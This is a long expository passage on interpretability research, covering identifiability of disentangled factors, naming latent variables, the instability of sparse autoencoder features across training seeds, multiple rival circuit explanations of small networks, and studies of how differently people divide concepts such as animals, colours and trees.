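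For each condition, Matthes and colleagues prove that a model recovers the factors if it fits the data and satisfies the same condition. The proofs rely on some technical assumptions and require the factors to be irreducible, meaning that none can be split into smaller parts that are independent in the same sense. A factor can have several dimensions, such as everything about one object. The model recovers the factors up to their order and any invertible transformation within each one.

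These results do not require statistical independence. The slide deck *Mechanistic Independence for Identifiable Disentanglement* points out that computers tend to appear together with desks. This could mislead a method that looks for statistically independent variables, but moving the computer doesn't move the desk.

Nobody has to choose a label or a pair here, so this is the strongest case of an assumption about the world fixing the factorization. But the resulting variables are not always the ones people use. Enlarging a disc on a black background changes the pixels at its edge, and brightening it changes those same pixels along with the rest of the disc. Brightness therefore affects every pixel that size affects, which violates both conditions about pixel overlap. These conditions could separate one disc from another, but would leave each disc's size and brightness in a single block.

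Some human choices also remain. Matthes and colleagues note that mechanistic independence, unlike statistical independence, has no universal definition, so someone must decide which version suits the data. The conditions about overlap and sparsity also depend on recording the scene as pixels. If a file stored the same picture as a sum of waves, moving one object would change nearly every number. The sparsity condition is intractable to optimise directly, so the researchers tested a substitute on synthetic data.

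### From a recovered variable to a named one

If the assumptions hold and training succeeds, the developers have a variable that depends only on size, but it has no name and its place in the list is arbitrary. According to Marconato and colleagues, naming it means taking the names the human observer already has for concepts and transferring them to the machine's variables so that each name keeps its meaning.

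They compare this to giving the person a set of knobs, one for each concept, and a display of the machine's variables. The person turns the "size" knob and watches. If one variable responds in a way that the person can predict, it can take the name "size". In the simplest setting, where each knob can turn without moving the others, the transfer works if every machine variable *M*ⱼ that is supposed to be readable has the form

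*M*ⱼ = μⱼ(*G*ᵢ, noise)

where *G*ᵢ is a single concept that the person understands. On average over the noise, *M*ⱼ must also obey their rule of always rising or always falling as *G*ᵢ rises. Marconato and colleagues call a representation that meets both conditions aligned. They prove that the equation alone is equivalent to disentanglement, so the rule is an extra demand.

Some identifiability theorems come closer than others to meeting the extra demand. With pairs, the remaining freedom is a continuous, one-to-one rescaling of each variable. If a factor takes an unbroken range of values, such a rescaling must either always rise or always fall, so it meets the demand. Mechanistic independence allows any invertible transformation within a block, which is a much weaker guarantee. An object's position could come out in slightly rotated coordinates, which people can follow, or in coordinates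 so warped that nobody could predict the effect of moving the object. Marconato and colleagues say user studies would have to determine which transformations people can follow.

A larger gap is that the theorems recover the factors that generated the data, while observers name things using their own concepts. A colour-blind person may not be able to read a variable that correctly tracks a difference between wavelengths in a picture, because they can't see that difference. Concepts also include beliefs about cause and effect. Someone who knows that heating metal changes its colour would not accept a variable as "temperature" if changing it had no such effect on the machine's variable for colour.

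Naming concepts takes far fewer examples when the representation is aligned. Varying each concept once is then enough, so 20 yes-or-no concepts need about 20 examples. Marconato and colleagues estimate that matching could take up to 2²⁰ examples, or about a million, without alignment. They don't claim that alignment guarantees understanding, since a reader may be inattentive or overloaded. Alignment also doesn't have to be perfect. A model that explains whether apples are ripe needs its "red" to match the user's, but its "blue" may never come up.

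Variable names can also be misleading. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2025) defines a model as interpretable to a user if running the model and translating its output always gives the same answer as translating its variables first and then working out the answer. In the paper's example, a model decides whether a digit is even, using variables with Latin names. When the picture shows a zero, the variable *unum* ("one") is on, *nulla* ("none") is off, and the output *par* ("even") is on. If the translation reads *unum* as "zero" and *nulla* as "one", both methods agree that the digit is even. The same translation also works when the picture shows a one.

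The model is consistent and its answers are right, but its words mean the opposite of what they mean in Latin. A user who read *unum* as "one" and switched it on to tell the model that the digit was a one would get the answer "even". Barbiero and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, which can arise when the data and the model allow several indistinguishable assignments of concepts. Choosing between them requires extra information. Developers can set what each word means during training, or use a probe afterwards to find which digit turns on *unum* and then swap the labels. A follow-up, *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026), argues that being able to predict a model's output is necessary but not enough. The model's variables must also mean what the user's concepts mean, and its reasoning must be of a kind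 that this user can follow.

### Testing the variables on people

Most work on disentanglement assumes that disentangled variables are easier for people to understand. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a target picture and a second picture generated by a model. They used a slider or set of buttons for each of the model's latent variables to make the second picture match the target. The idea was that people who understood the controls would know which one to move and how far. On synthetic data, a match required 90% agreement, and participants could skip a question after trying for 30 seconds.

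The experiment used two synthetic datasets, each with five known factors. dSprites contains simple figures that vary in shape, size, rotation and position, while Sinelines contains graphs that each combine a straight line with a wave. For each dataset, 15 online workers attempted five questions with each of three models. One model used the known factors as its controls. The others were a VAE and an ordinary autoencoder, whose variables were heavily entangled. The table gives the average share of questions that workers solved.

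| Model | dSprites | Sinelines |
|---|---|---|
| Known factors | 75% | 83% |
| VAE | 51% | 63% |
| Autoencoder | 15% | 34% |

The ranking matches the models' disentanglement scores, and the differences between the top and bottom rows are far too large to be chance. The VAE's middle position is less certain.

A simpler test did not detect the difference. Other participants saw static examples and guessed whether a hidden variable was low, medium or high. In one version of this test with Sinelines, they did better with the autoencoder (81% correct) than with the known factors (65%). People who talked through their reasoning said they matched pictures by eye without trying to work out what the variables meant. Some of the known factors were also hard to judge from still pictures. For example, a rotation close to zero looks almost the same as one close to a full turn.

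Ross and colleagues then moved to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with no known list of factors. They recruited 105 online workers, 15 for each of seven models. With five latent variables, participants solved 38% of the questions for the autoencoder, 40% for the VAE and 62% for β-TCVAE, which is trained to make its variables more independent. They did best, at 73%, with a version of β-TCVAE that was also trained to keep the digit's identity in a separate variable. With ten variables, the autoencoder fell to 35% and the version with a digit variable to 71%. The analysis included only people who had solved at least one question, which was 42% of those who tried the ten-variable autoencoder and 88% of those who tried the ten-variable version with a digit variable. The averages therefore probably understate the gap between these two models.

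Ten students also worked on the digits while thinking aloud. Only about a fifth could label any of the autoencoder's variables, but everyone could label at least one in each of the other two models they tried. Students often agreed on labels for the model with a digit variable. Four of the five who used its five-variable version called that variable something like "number" or "digit". The labels for plain β-TCVAE were less consistent. One student called one of its variables "thickness", another called it "closedness", and others described it by the digits it seemed to change between. A student who felt able to follow some of these variables complained that "there's not an agreed upon word for it".

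These results support the view that disentanglement helps people, at least for models with five or ten variables. Ross and colleagues suspect that a model with 100 variables might be unreadable however well it separated them, unless people had to consider only a few at a time. The study is weaker evidence about which factorization people need. The most readable synthetic models used factors people had designed, and the most readable digit model had learned from human labels. No participant tried a model that cleanly separated a different but equally complete set of factors. The closest case was a VAE in the pilot study that moved shapes diagonally instead of sideways and up or down. The participant noticed what those controls did but found them confusing and had to experiment more. The movement was also nonlinear, so the slanted axes may not have been the only problem.

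## Do trained networks have one factorization of their own?

All the methods so far train a new model around some added assumption. Another proposal is to take a network that already works and identify the variables it computes with. Researchers can inspect every weight and change any activation, which is far more access than a learner has to the scene behind a photograph. A network that detects whether two lamps match might first compute the state of each lamp, or it might reach the answer some other way. It seems that careful study could settle which it does, without anyone having to choose the variables.

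### How a sparse autoencoder works

Many single neurons respond to unrelated things, which makes them poor candidates for these variables. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (Longon, Klindt and Khosla, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to parts of both cats and cars. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. These directions overlap, which causes little interference if few features are active at once. Researchers train a second, smaller network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to recover the directions.

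Let *x* be the activations at one point in the network for one piece of text. The SAE computes

*h* = σ(*Ex* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Dh* + *c*

The encoder *E* turns the activations into a much longer list of feature values *h*, and the function σ sets most of these to zero. The decoder *D* then rebuilds the activations by adding up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its value. Training minimises

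‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × penalty for active features

The L1 penalty is the sum of the feature values. A TopK SAE needs no such penalty, because it keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. A person or another language model labels a feature by reading the passages that activate it.

Sparsity is supposed to single out one factorization where independence could not. Suppose two features are never active together, so the activations all lie along two perpendicular lines. Axes along those lines describe each activation with one nonzero number, while axes turned by 45 degrees need two. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) applies a theorem that extends this to dictionaries with more features than neurons. If at most *k* features are active at a time, and no two different combinations of up to *k* features produce the same activations, a sufficiently varied set of examples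 determines the dictionary up to order and scale. For 16 features with three active at a time, the set used in the theorem has 940,800 examples. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Song and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on 50,000 synthetic examples with the same number of total and active features, and the learned directions had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true ones, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

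### Same network, different seeds

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested whether two SAEs trained on the same real language model learn the same dictionary. They trained two SAEs, each with about 32,000 features, on one layer of the small model Pythia 160M. The SAEs received the same data in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights.

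The features come in no particular order, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair them up. They measured the similarity of two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity, once for the encoder directions and once for the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

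Only 42% of the features passed. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% passed with a dictionary of 131,000 features. When the researchers trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched features were readable, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs trained with the L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE provides a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a list of the features the model truly uses.

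Later studies are more encouraging, though they measure different things. Song and colleagues report a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations, but this is the average similarity of matched features, so it can't be compared with the 42%. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature of one SAE reappeared in the others. They compared only decoder directions, again with a threshold of 0.7. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The table compares this type of SAE with three others with roughly as many active features. A feature counts as "stable" if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and "unstable" if it reappeared in at most 5%.

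| Type of SAE | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 penalty | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 88% | 72% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gives the most repeatable dictionary but the least accurate reconstruction. More training makes TopK SAEs more repeatable only up to a point, since about 8% of their features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens of text.

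The unstable features also matter less. Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features and, in a separate test, four times as many unstable ones, to compensate for unstable features being active less often. Removing the stable features worsened both the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token prediction much more. Unstable features often respond to word fragments or punctuation, while stable ones more often track phrases and broader meanings.

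Individual unstable directions rarely recurred across runs, but they lay in much the same lower-dimensional region. As with the two disc programs, the runs share a plane but not the axes within it. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with synthetic data in 32 dimensions, where 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 shared a single plane. The SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly in every run, while features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The researchers caution that this may not explain all the instability in real models.

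Training choices can make features much more consistent across seeds, sometimes by discarding features. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) added a penalty on large weights. On Pythia 70M, the proportion of live features shared across three seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But in the configuration they examined most closely, the penalty also cut the number of live features from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features grew much less than the proportion did, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit comes from reaching a better dictionary size.

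### Blue squares and Einstein

Even if training produced the same dictionary every time, its features could still be too coarse or too fine. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of features canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature splits into smaller ones). They tested for completeness and atomicity in GPT-2, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

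To test completeness, the researchers "stitched" features from a larger SAE into a smaller one. Features with no close counterpart in the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstruction, which means it had been missing information. For example, an SAE with 1,536 features had one for the phrase "make sure", which an SAE with 768 features lacked. Features with a close counterpart tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then included the same information twice. These features helped only when they replaced their counterparts.

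The larger dictionary's features were not atomic either. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one might have a feature for each of the nine combinations, and only "blue square" would be active. The larger dictionary adds no new information, but the pressure for sparsity favours it.

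Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations with a meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the feature directions of another SAE. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. The meta-SAE rebuilt 49,152 directions from 2,304 features, using about four per direction, and captured 55% of their variance. This shows that many features share simpler components, but those components leave 45% of the variance unexplained. Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes for each task, and are unsure whether canonical units exist.

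### Do the usual tests detect real features?

A sensible label is weak evidence that a feature is part of the network's computation. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, few features recurred across seeds, yet automatically generated labels could still score well.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. In the mildest version, each feature's direction started out random and had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting point. These SAEs scored 0.88 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. On a test of causal editing, such as changing which country Paris is in without changing the language its people speak, they scored 0.73, against 0.72 for fully trained ones. A similarity of 0.8 still allows a direction to turn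 by up to 37 degrees, which makes the comparison a little less damning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to around 0.6.

Korznikov and colleagues also created synthetic activations from 3,200 known features, some much rarer than others. Three of the four types of SAE recovered only 7–9% of these features, even though they explained 71% of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The researchers present all this as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

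### One XOR gate, thousands of explanations

SAEs may be a poor search method. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) avoided this concern in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* by studying networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In the lamp example, XOR means "the lamps do not match".

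They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right answers by themselves. Of all the possible circuits, 85 did so perfectly. They then tried to read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into a 0 range and a 1 range that fit the gates feeding into it. The circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. One way to compute a mismatch is "at least one lamp is on, but not both". Another is "only the left is on, or only the right is on". The first has an intermediate variable, "both on", that the second lacks. To test whether certain neurons carry "both on", a researcher can run the network with only the left lamp on, but overwrite those neurons with their values from a run with both lamps on. If the network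 implements the first algorithm there, its answer should change from "mismatch" to "match". A mapping is perfect if the network and the algorithm agree after every such swap. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, including some for each. (They left out any mapping contained in a larger one.)

Several explanations of a network can be compatible, just as a biologist can describe an organ or its cells without contradiction. Méloux and colleagues therefore call two explanations incompatible only if they are meant to explain the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but differ in the algorithm or in which parts of the network carry it out. Most of the explanations they found are incompatible in this sense.

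The count may overstate the difficulty, because a circuit that works alone shows what that part of the network could do, not what it contributes to the whole. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria that would also require an explanation to justify leaving out the other parts. They doubt that simplicity alone could decide between explanations, since it seems odd to reject a completely different one just because it has one extra node.

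It's also unclear how far the result extends beyond toy networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, and language models perform far more than four tasks. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear in large models, but say that someone would have to show why.

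### How freely can a mapping be fitted?

In large networks, researchers can't check every group of neurons, so they train a function, called an alignment map, to find the part of the activations that behaves like a given variable. But the map, rather than the network, may be computing that variable. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that with unrestricted maps, any network that solves a task can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for it. Their main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations and that every layer has activations that would produce each possible output.

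The theorem only covers networks that can do the task, but the experiments also tested untrained ones. The task was to work out which of two people receives something in a short story. Sutter and colleagues used nonlinear maps to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, and the swaps succeeded 100% of the time. Linear maps came close to this only in a fully trained model, so allowing only linear maps makes the test much more informative. But this restriction assumes that networks encode their variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) noted that nobody had yet found a clear exception in a pretrained large language model, although small recurrent networks do have nonlinear representations.

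Even linear maps can mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" variable that Llama 3.1 8B might use to add two-digit numbers. The sum 27 + 64 involves a carry and 18 + 11 does not, so copying the variable's value from 18 + 11 into 27 + 64 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Using a linear map, they found a two-dimensional subspace of the activations where such swaps worked well. But when they deleted that subspace, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% before.

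Their explanation is that the map had joined two unrelated directions. One separates sums that involve a carry from those that don't, and the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. Joining them produces a variable that responds to the carry and changes the answer, even if the model never connects the two directions. Joining directions in the same way made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English verbs don't depend on gender. The researchers acknowledge that the deletion test isn't conclusive, because networks can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

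### No single factorization, or no adequate tool?

Much of this evidence shows only that current tools would fail to find a network's own factorization, though it is often taken to show that none exists. In Korznikov and colleagues' synthetic data, the true features existed by construction and most SAEs missed them. The 20 features that shared a plane in Gerasimov and colleagues' simulation were just as real as the 80 that the SAEs recovered. The carry variable suggests that some rival explanations are wrong. There is also some evidence of hidden shared structure. Longon and colleagues found that toy networks trained from different seeds can spread the same features across their neurons in different ways, and that SAEs help reveal the overlap.

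The XOR results are better evidence for the stronger conclusion because the search was exhaustive. But they depend on what counts as an explanation, and a stricter definition might leave fewer candidates.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question why anyone should expect a single factorization. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and molecules without treating one level as the real one. On this view, it isn't a problem that one dictionary has "blue" and "square" while another has "blue square". The argument is convincing for Leask and colleagues' results but less so for the XOR network, because the rival explanations there simplify the network in the same way.

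Most plausibly, a trained network determines part of its factorization but not all of it. About half of the TopK features in GPT-2 came back in nearly every run, and most of these disappeared when the weights were random, so they must reflect something the network learned. But their recurrence doesn't prove that they are the network's only natural units. β-VAEs also found the same factors repeatedly, because a bias in the method happened to suit the images. An SAE with a different size or penalty might find other features just as reliably.

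### Is it enough to predict and control?

Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic position on which an explanation doesn't have to be unique, as long as it serves its purpose, such as predicting or controlling what a network will do. In physics, for example, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics use different basic quantities but make identical predictions. Williams and colleagues likewise want to judge decompositions by how well they support understanding, prediction and intervention. Barez and colleagues advise researchers to present SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition, and to report how stable the features are across seeds.

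"Control" can mean several things. Overwriting the supposed carry variable changed Llama's answers, but deleting it barely affected the model's ability to add. A developer who found a similar variable for some harmful behaviour might be able to use it to trigger the behaviour, yet fail to remove the behaviour by deleting the variable.

Barez and colleagues recommend three checks that separate these cases. Deleting the feature should remove the concept from the model's responses, activating it alone should produce the corresponding behaviour, and its effects should not extend to other concepts. The carry variable would fail the first check. A genuine feature might also fail it if it has a backup elsewhere in the network, so a failure needs further investigation.

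The pragmatic position also leaves researchers with the choice that reading variables off the network was meant to avoid. They still have to pick a dictionary size, a penalty and a test, and the best ones depend on what they want to predict or control. They could agree on a standard dictionary, perhaps one built from features that recur across many runs, as Gerasimov and colleagues did with little loss of accuracy. This would make their results easier to compare, but the dictionary would still be their choice rather than the network's own factorization.

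## Do people divide the same domain the same way?

If neither the data nor the network determines a single factorization, developers can still ask people which variables they use. This is simplest if everyone gives the same answer.

People can disagree about a domain by drawing different boundaries on the same dimension or by using different dimensions. Suppose two people sort discs by size, but one calls a disc large from 5 centimetres and the other from 8. A model with one unit for size could serve them both. A third person might sort the discs by how near they look, which combines size and brightness. No cut-off for size would reproduce that person's groups, so the model would need a different variable.

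### Is a penguin more like a chicken or a whale?

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of an ordinary concept exist. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks. Half judged animals and half judged politicians. Each participant saw one target, such as "finch", with 36 pairs of other animals or politicians, and chose which of each pair was more similar to the target. Every pair came up twice. Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with each answer.

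People repeated their own answer 88% of the time. Agreement between different people averaged 50%, ranging from 33% to 62% across concepts. Marti and colleagues conclude that two people picked at random are as likely to disagree as to agree. But these can't be simple percentages of matching answers. If a proportion *p* of people choose one of two options, two random people match with probability

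*p*² + (1 − *p*)²

which is never below one half. An average of 33% is therefore impossible, and 50% would require an almost even split on every question. The paper's main text does not define the measure, so the 88% and the 50% may not be on the same scale.

The count of versions doesn't rely on the 50% figure. It comes from a statistical method, called a Chinese restaurant process, that sorts people into groups by their 36 answers without fixing the number of groups in advance. The method prefers fewer groups, but it also assumes that members of a group answer alike, apart from some noise. For each question, a group has its own probability *p* of choosing one of the options, drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. Averaging the formula above over that distribution gives

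probability that two members agree = (α + 1)/(2α + 1)

Marti and colleagues set α to 0.16, which gives two members of a group an expected 0.88 chance of answering a question the same way. That is about how often one person repeats their own earlier answer. Two members would therefore differ on about four of the 36 questions through noise alone. If two sets of people consistently differ on 15 questions, separate groups explain the answers better.

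With about 90 people per target, the method found 5 to 13 groups for each animal and 9 to 19 for each politician. To estimate how many versions the sample had missed, the researchers borrowed a formula that ecologists use to count unseen species. In its basic form,

estimated total = observed groups + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁²/(2*f*₂)

where *n* is the number of people, *f*₁ the number of groups with one member, and *f*₂ the number with two. For example, if 90 people fell into ten groups, of which four had one member and two had two, the estimate would be about 14. The researchers' estimates ran from about 5 to 50, which their abstract rounds to "at least ten to thirty" versions. Two random people had the same version of an animal concept 14–70% of the time, depending on the animal, and of a politician 13–33% of the time.

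Most participants did not expect this. They guessed that about two thirds of the others shared an answer, whether the actual share was almost zero or four fifths. Their guesses rose only for the most widely shared answers.

The exact number of versions is uncertain. The method assumes the same level of noise for everyone, so a participant who clicked carelessly could be counted as holding a separate version of the concept. The ecological formula also gives extra weight to groups of one. People answered both rounds in a single session, so some of their consistency may come from memory. But 36 questions about ten animals are a coarse test, and Marti and colleagues expect that more questions or a less homogeneous sample would reveal more versions.

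Similarity judgments are also an indirect measure of a concept. A penguin resembles a chicken in being a bird and a whale in living in the sea. People who disagree about which one it resembles more may know the same facts but weigh them differently. The method compares people's answers but not their reasons, so it can't show whether they use different dimensions or only draw different boundaries.

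A second experiment comes closer to separating these. Marti and colleagues asked 1,000 people on Prolific whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two animals or two politicians. The number of groups was similar, at 6 to 11 for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people split over whether seals are graceful. Because everyone judged the same adjectives, the split suggests that people draw different boundaries on a shared dimension. The researchers acknowledge that it could also mean people understand "graceful" differently.

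Developers who collect labels for a concept bottleneck ask similar questions. If 55% of annotators call a seal graceful, a majority vote like the one in the bird dataset labels every seal graceful, and 45% of readers would consider the label wrong. Judging whether a chatbot's reply is "harmful" or "unsafe" seems closer to judging whether a seal is graceful than whether it has feathers, so careful annotators may disagree about safety labels too. Asking each annotator every question twice would help to distinguish this disagreement from carelessness, because annotators with a different concept give the same answer both times, unlike careless ones.

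### Colours with and without names

Colour is a good test of how much category boundaries vary, because researchers can show the same physical samples to speakers of any language. Zuni has no word for orange and uses its word for yellow instead, according to *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?* (2017). In Berinmo, one category covers most of what English speakers call green and blue. Italian, by contrast, divides what English speakers call blue into *blu* and *azzurro*.

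These differences have limits. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a comparison of 20 languages and argued that eleven basic colour categories are universal. *Comparing Distributions of Color Words* reports their finding that the borders between colours tend to run through roughly the same areas, even though languages have different numbers of colour words.

Berlin and Kay's first sample included many languages of industrialised societies, whose speakers might have influenced one another. Between 1976 and 1980, the World Color Survey, whose design is described in *Individual Biases, Cultural Evolution, and the Statistical Nature of Language Universals*, collected data on 110 unwritten languages from small-scale societies. An average of 24 speakers per language named 330 colour chips, one at a time. *The Biological Basis of a Universal Constraint on Color Naming* reports that statistical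 analyses of the answers have provided new evidence of universal constraints on how languages divide colours.

Speakers of the same language can name colours differently, even when a pattern holds across languages. *The color communication game* (2023) notes considerable diversity in their colour vocabulary. The Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, are an extreme case. In *Hadza Color Terms Are Sparse, Diverse, and Distributed* (2016), Lindsey, Brown and colleagues report that Hadza speakers left many samples unnamed and agreed little about most samples. But when the researchers analysed how each individual used colour words, they found early forms of the categories familiar from other languages. These universal categories were spread across the community, even though its members did not share a vocabulary. Witzel objects in *New Insights Into the Evolution of Color Terms* (2016) that the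 samples varied strongly in saturation, which could have affected how consistently people named them. Lindsey and colleagues call this interesting but say it does not change their conclusions.

The World Color Survey provides evidence about where people draw boundaries between colors, but little about which dimensions they use, because its designers had already chosen the dimensions. Of the 330 chips, 320 formed a grid of 40 hues by eight levels of lightness, each at the highest available saturation, and the other ten ran from black to white. Speakers could divide this grid anywhere, but the chips could not show whether a word also depended on a surface being shiny or wet. The survey suggests that a model's continuous variables for hue and lightness could serve both Zuni and English speakers, whereas a yes-or-no unit for "orange" would not.

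### What tree experts see in a tree

To find out whether people use different dimensions, researchers have to let them choose their own. Douglas Medin and colleagues did this in 1997 with 24 tree experts from the Chicago area, in a study that Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) describe in *Tall is typical*. The experts were five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten parks maintenance workers. Each sorted cards naming 48 kinds of tree into as many groups as they liked, putting together those that "go together by nature". They then merged their groups into larger ones, split them into smaller ones, and explained their choices.

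Each expert's groupings formed a hierarchy, and the researchers counted the links between each pair of trees to measure how far apart the expert had placed them. The taxonomists' distances correlated at 0.97 with those in the scientific classification, and none of their groups were based on how the trees are used. Landscapers made the most use-based groups, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers often had a group of "weed trees", which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of work.

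The experts sorted the trees along different dimensions. Sorting by botanical relatedness does not put the street trees together, wherever one draws the boundaries. But most of the experts' groups were botanical or based on the trees' form, and a statistical test found an underlying consensus across all 24 experts.

The landscapers used different dimensions for different tasks. When they had to reason about unfamiliar properties of trees, they relied on scientifically relevant dimensions instead of the trees' uses. Even a single reader may therefore need more than one factorization of the same domain.

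Lynch and colleagues then asked the same experts and 20 university students to rate how good an example of a tree each kind was. The table shows how strongly the ratings correlated with a tree's height and weediness after controlling for other factors.

| Group | Height | Weediness |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.10 | −0.21 |
| Maintenance workers | 0.26 | −0.55 |
| Taxonomists | 0.60 | −0.50 |
| Landscapers | 0.57 | −0.45 |

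Familiarity predicted the students' ratings, with a correlation of 0.88, but neither factor did so reliably. Few students had heard of the Amur maple, yet they ranked it first, perhaps because they knew other maples. The experts ranked it 46th out of 48. To students, "a typical tree" meant roughly "a tree I know", while to experts it meant a tall one that causes no trouble. The kinds of expert differed less from one another, with a correlation of at least 0.75 between the average ratings of any two groups. There were only five taxonomists, so small differences between the columns mean little.

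### Oaks and trout

The cards already had names on them, so nobody in the tree study had to decide what counts as one kind of tree. People seem to agree much more about that. Atran, Medin and Ross write in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge* that anthropological research suggests all societies classify plants and animals in similar ways. The anthropologist Brent Berlin argued that traditional societies share a privileged level of classification, the folk-generic rank. It contains kinds with simple names, such as oak, trout and tiger, which people can recognise without close study. "Red oak" is below this rank, and "tree" is above it.

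Psychologists led by Eleanor Rosch found a different privileged level among students in Berkeley. The students listed many common features for "tree" and "fish" but few additional ones for "maple" or "trout". This looked like an effect of expertise, since students know less about nature than the people Berlin studied.

Coley, Medin and colleagues (1996), in *Inductive Reasoning in Folkbiological Thought*, tested a different use of categories, predicting unknown properties. They asked American students questions such as how likely it was that all fish have an enzyme if all trout have it. They asked the Itzaj Maya, who live in Guatemala's rainforest and know its wildlife well, similar questions about diseases in local species. Both groups generalised readily from one kind of oak to all oaks, but much less readily from oaks to all trees. For both groups, the broadest category that supported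 confident predictions was the folk-generic one, such as oak.

Coley and colleagues suspect that the two groups reached the same level in different ways, and that the Itzaj may rely on experience while the students rely on language. A student who knows nothing about oaks can still tell from the name that a red oak is a kind of oak, and may assume that things that share a name have much in common. If so, people can agree on where to divide nature without sharing much knowledge of the resulting groups.

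People can also agree on the divisions but differ over what matters. Lynch and colleagues describe a study in which the anthropologist Scott Atran used 104 pictures of Central American birds. For both American students and the Itzaj, small perching birds such as sparrows were on average the most similar to other birds. But when asked for the "truest" birds, the students chose perching birds, while the Itzaj chose turkeys, explaining that the wild turkey is beautiful and its meat is tasty.

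People also seem to agree less about categories above the folk-generic rank. *Symmetry in category systems across languages* (2026) reports that critics of earlier work on "life-forms", the rank of trees and fish, object that the notion does not apply across languages and leaves out many broad categories of practical importance. This suggests that in a readable model, a concept such as "oak" would suit more readers than "weed tree" or "good example of a tree".

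### Talking without sharing concepts

People with different concepts talk to each other all the time, usually successfully. The usual explanation is that members of a community grow up in similar surroundings and so acquire similar concepts. Kabbach and Herbelot (2021), in *Avoiding Conflict*, argue that this similarity may be unnecessary. In an example they adapt, one person has only seen tiny dogs and another only large working dogs. Their concepts of a dog differ but are compatible, so the two can tell each other that they like dogs and have one at home without noticing a problem.

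Kabbach and Herbelot tested the idea on computer models, not people. Each model represented words as lists of numbers, based on which other words appeared nearby in a collection of texts. Different collections stood in for speakers with different experience. They broke each model down into many dimensions and looked for a selection that would make two models' whole systems of words more alike. Selecting strongly correlated pairs of dimensions worked, but selecting uncorrelated dimensions very often worked too. Kabbach and Herbelot conclude that communication is better described as avoiding conflict than as maximising agreement.

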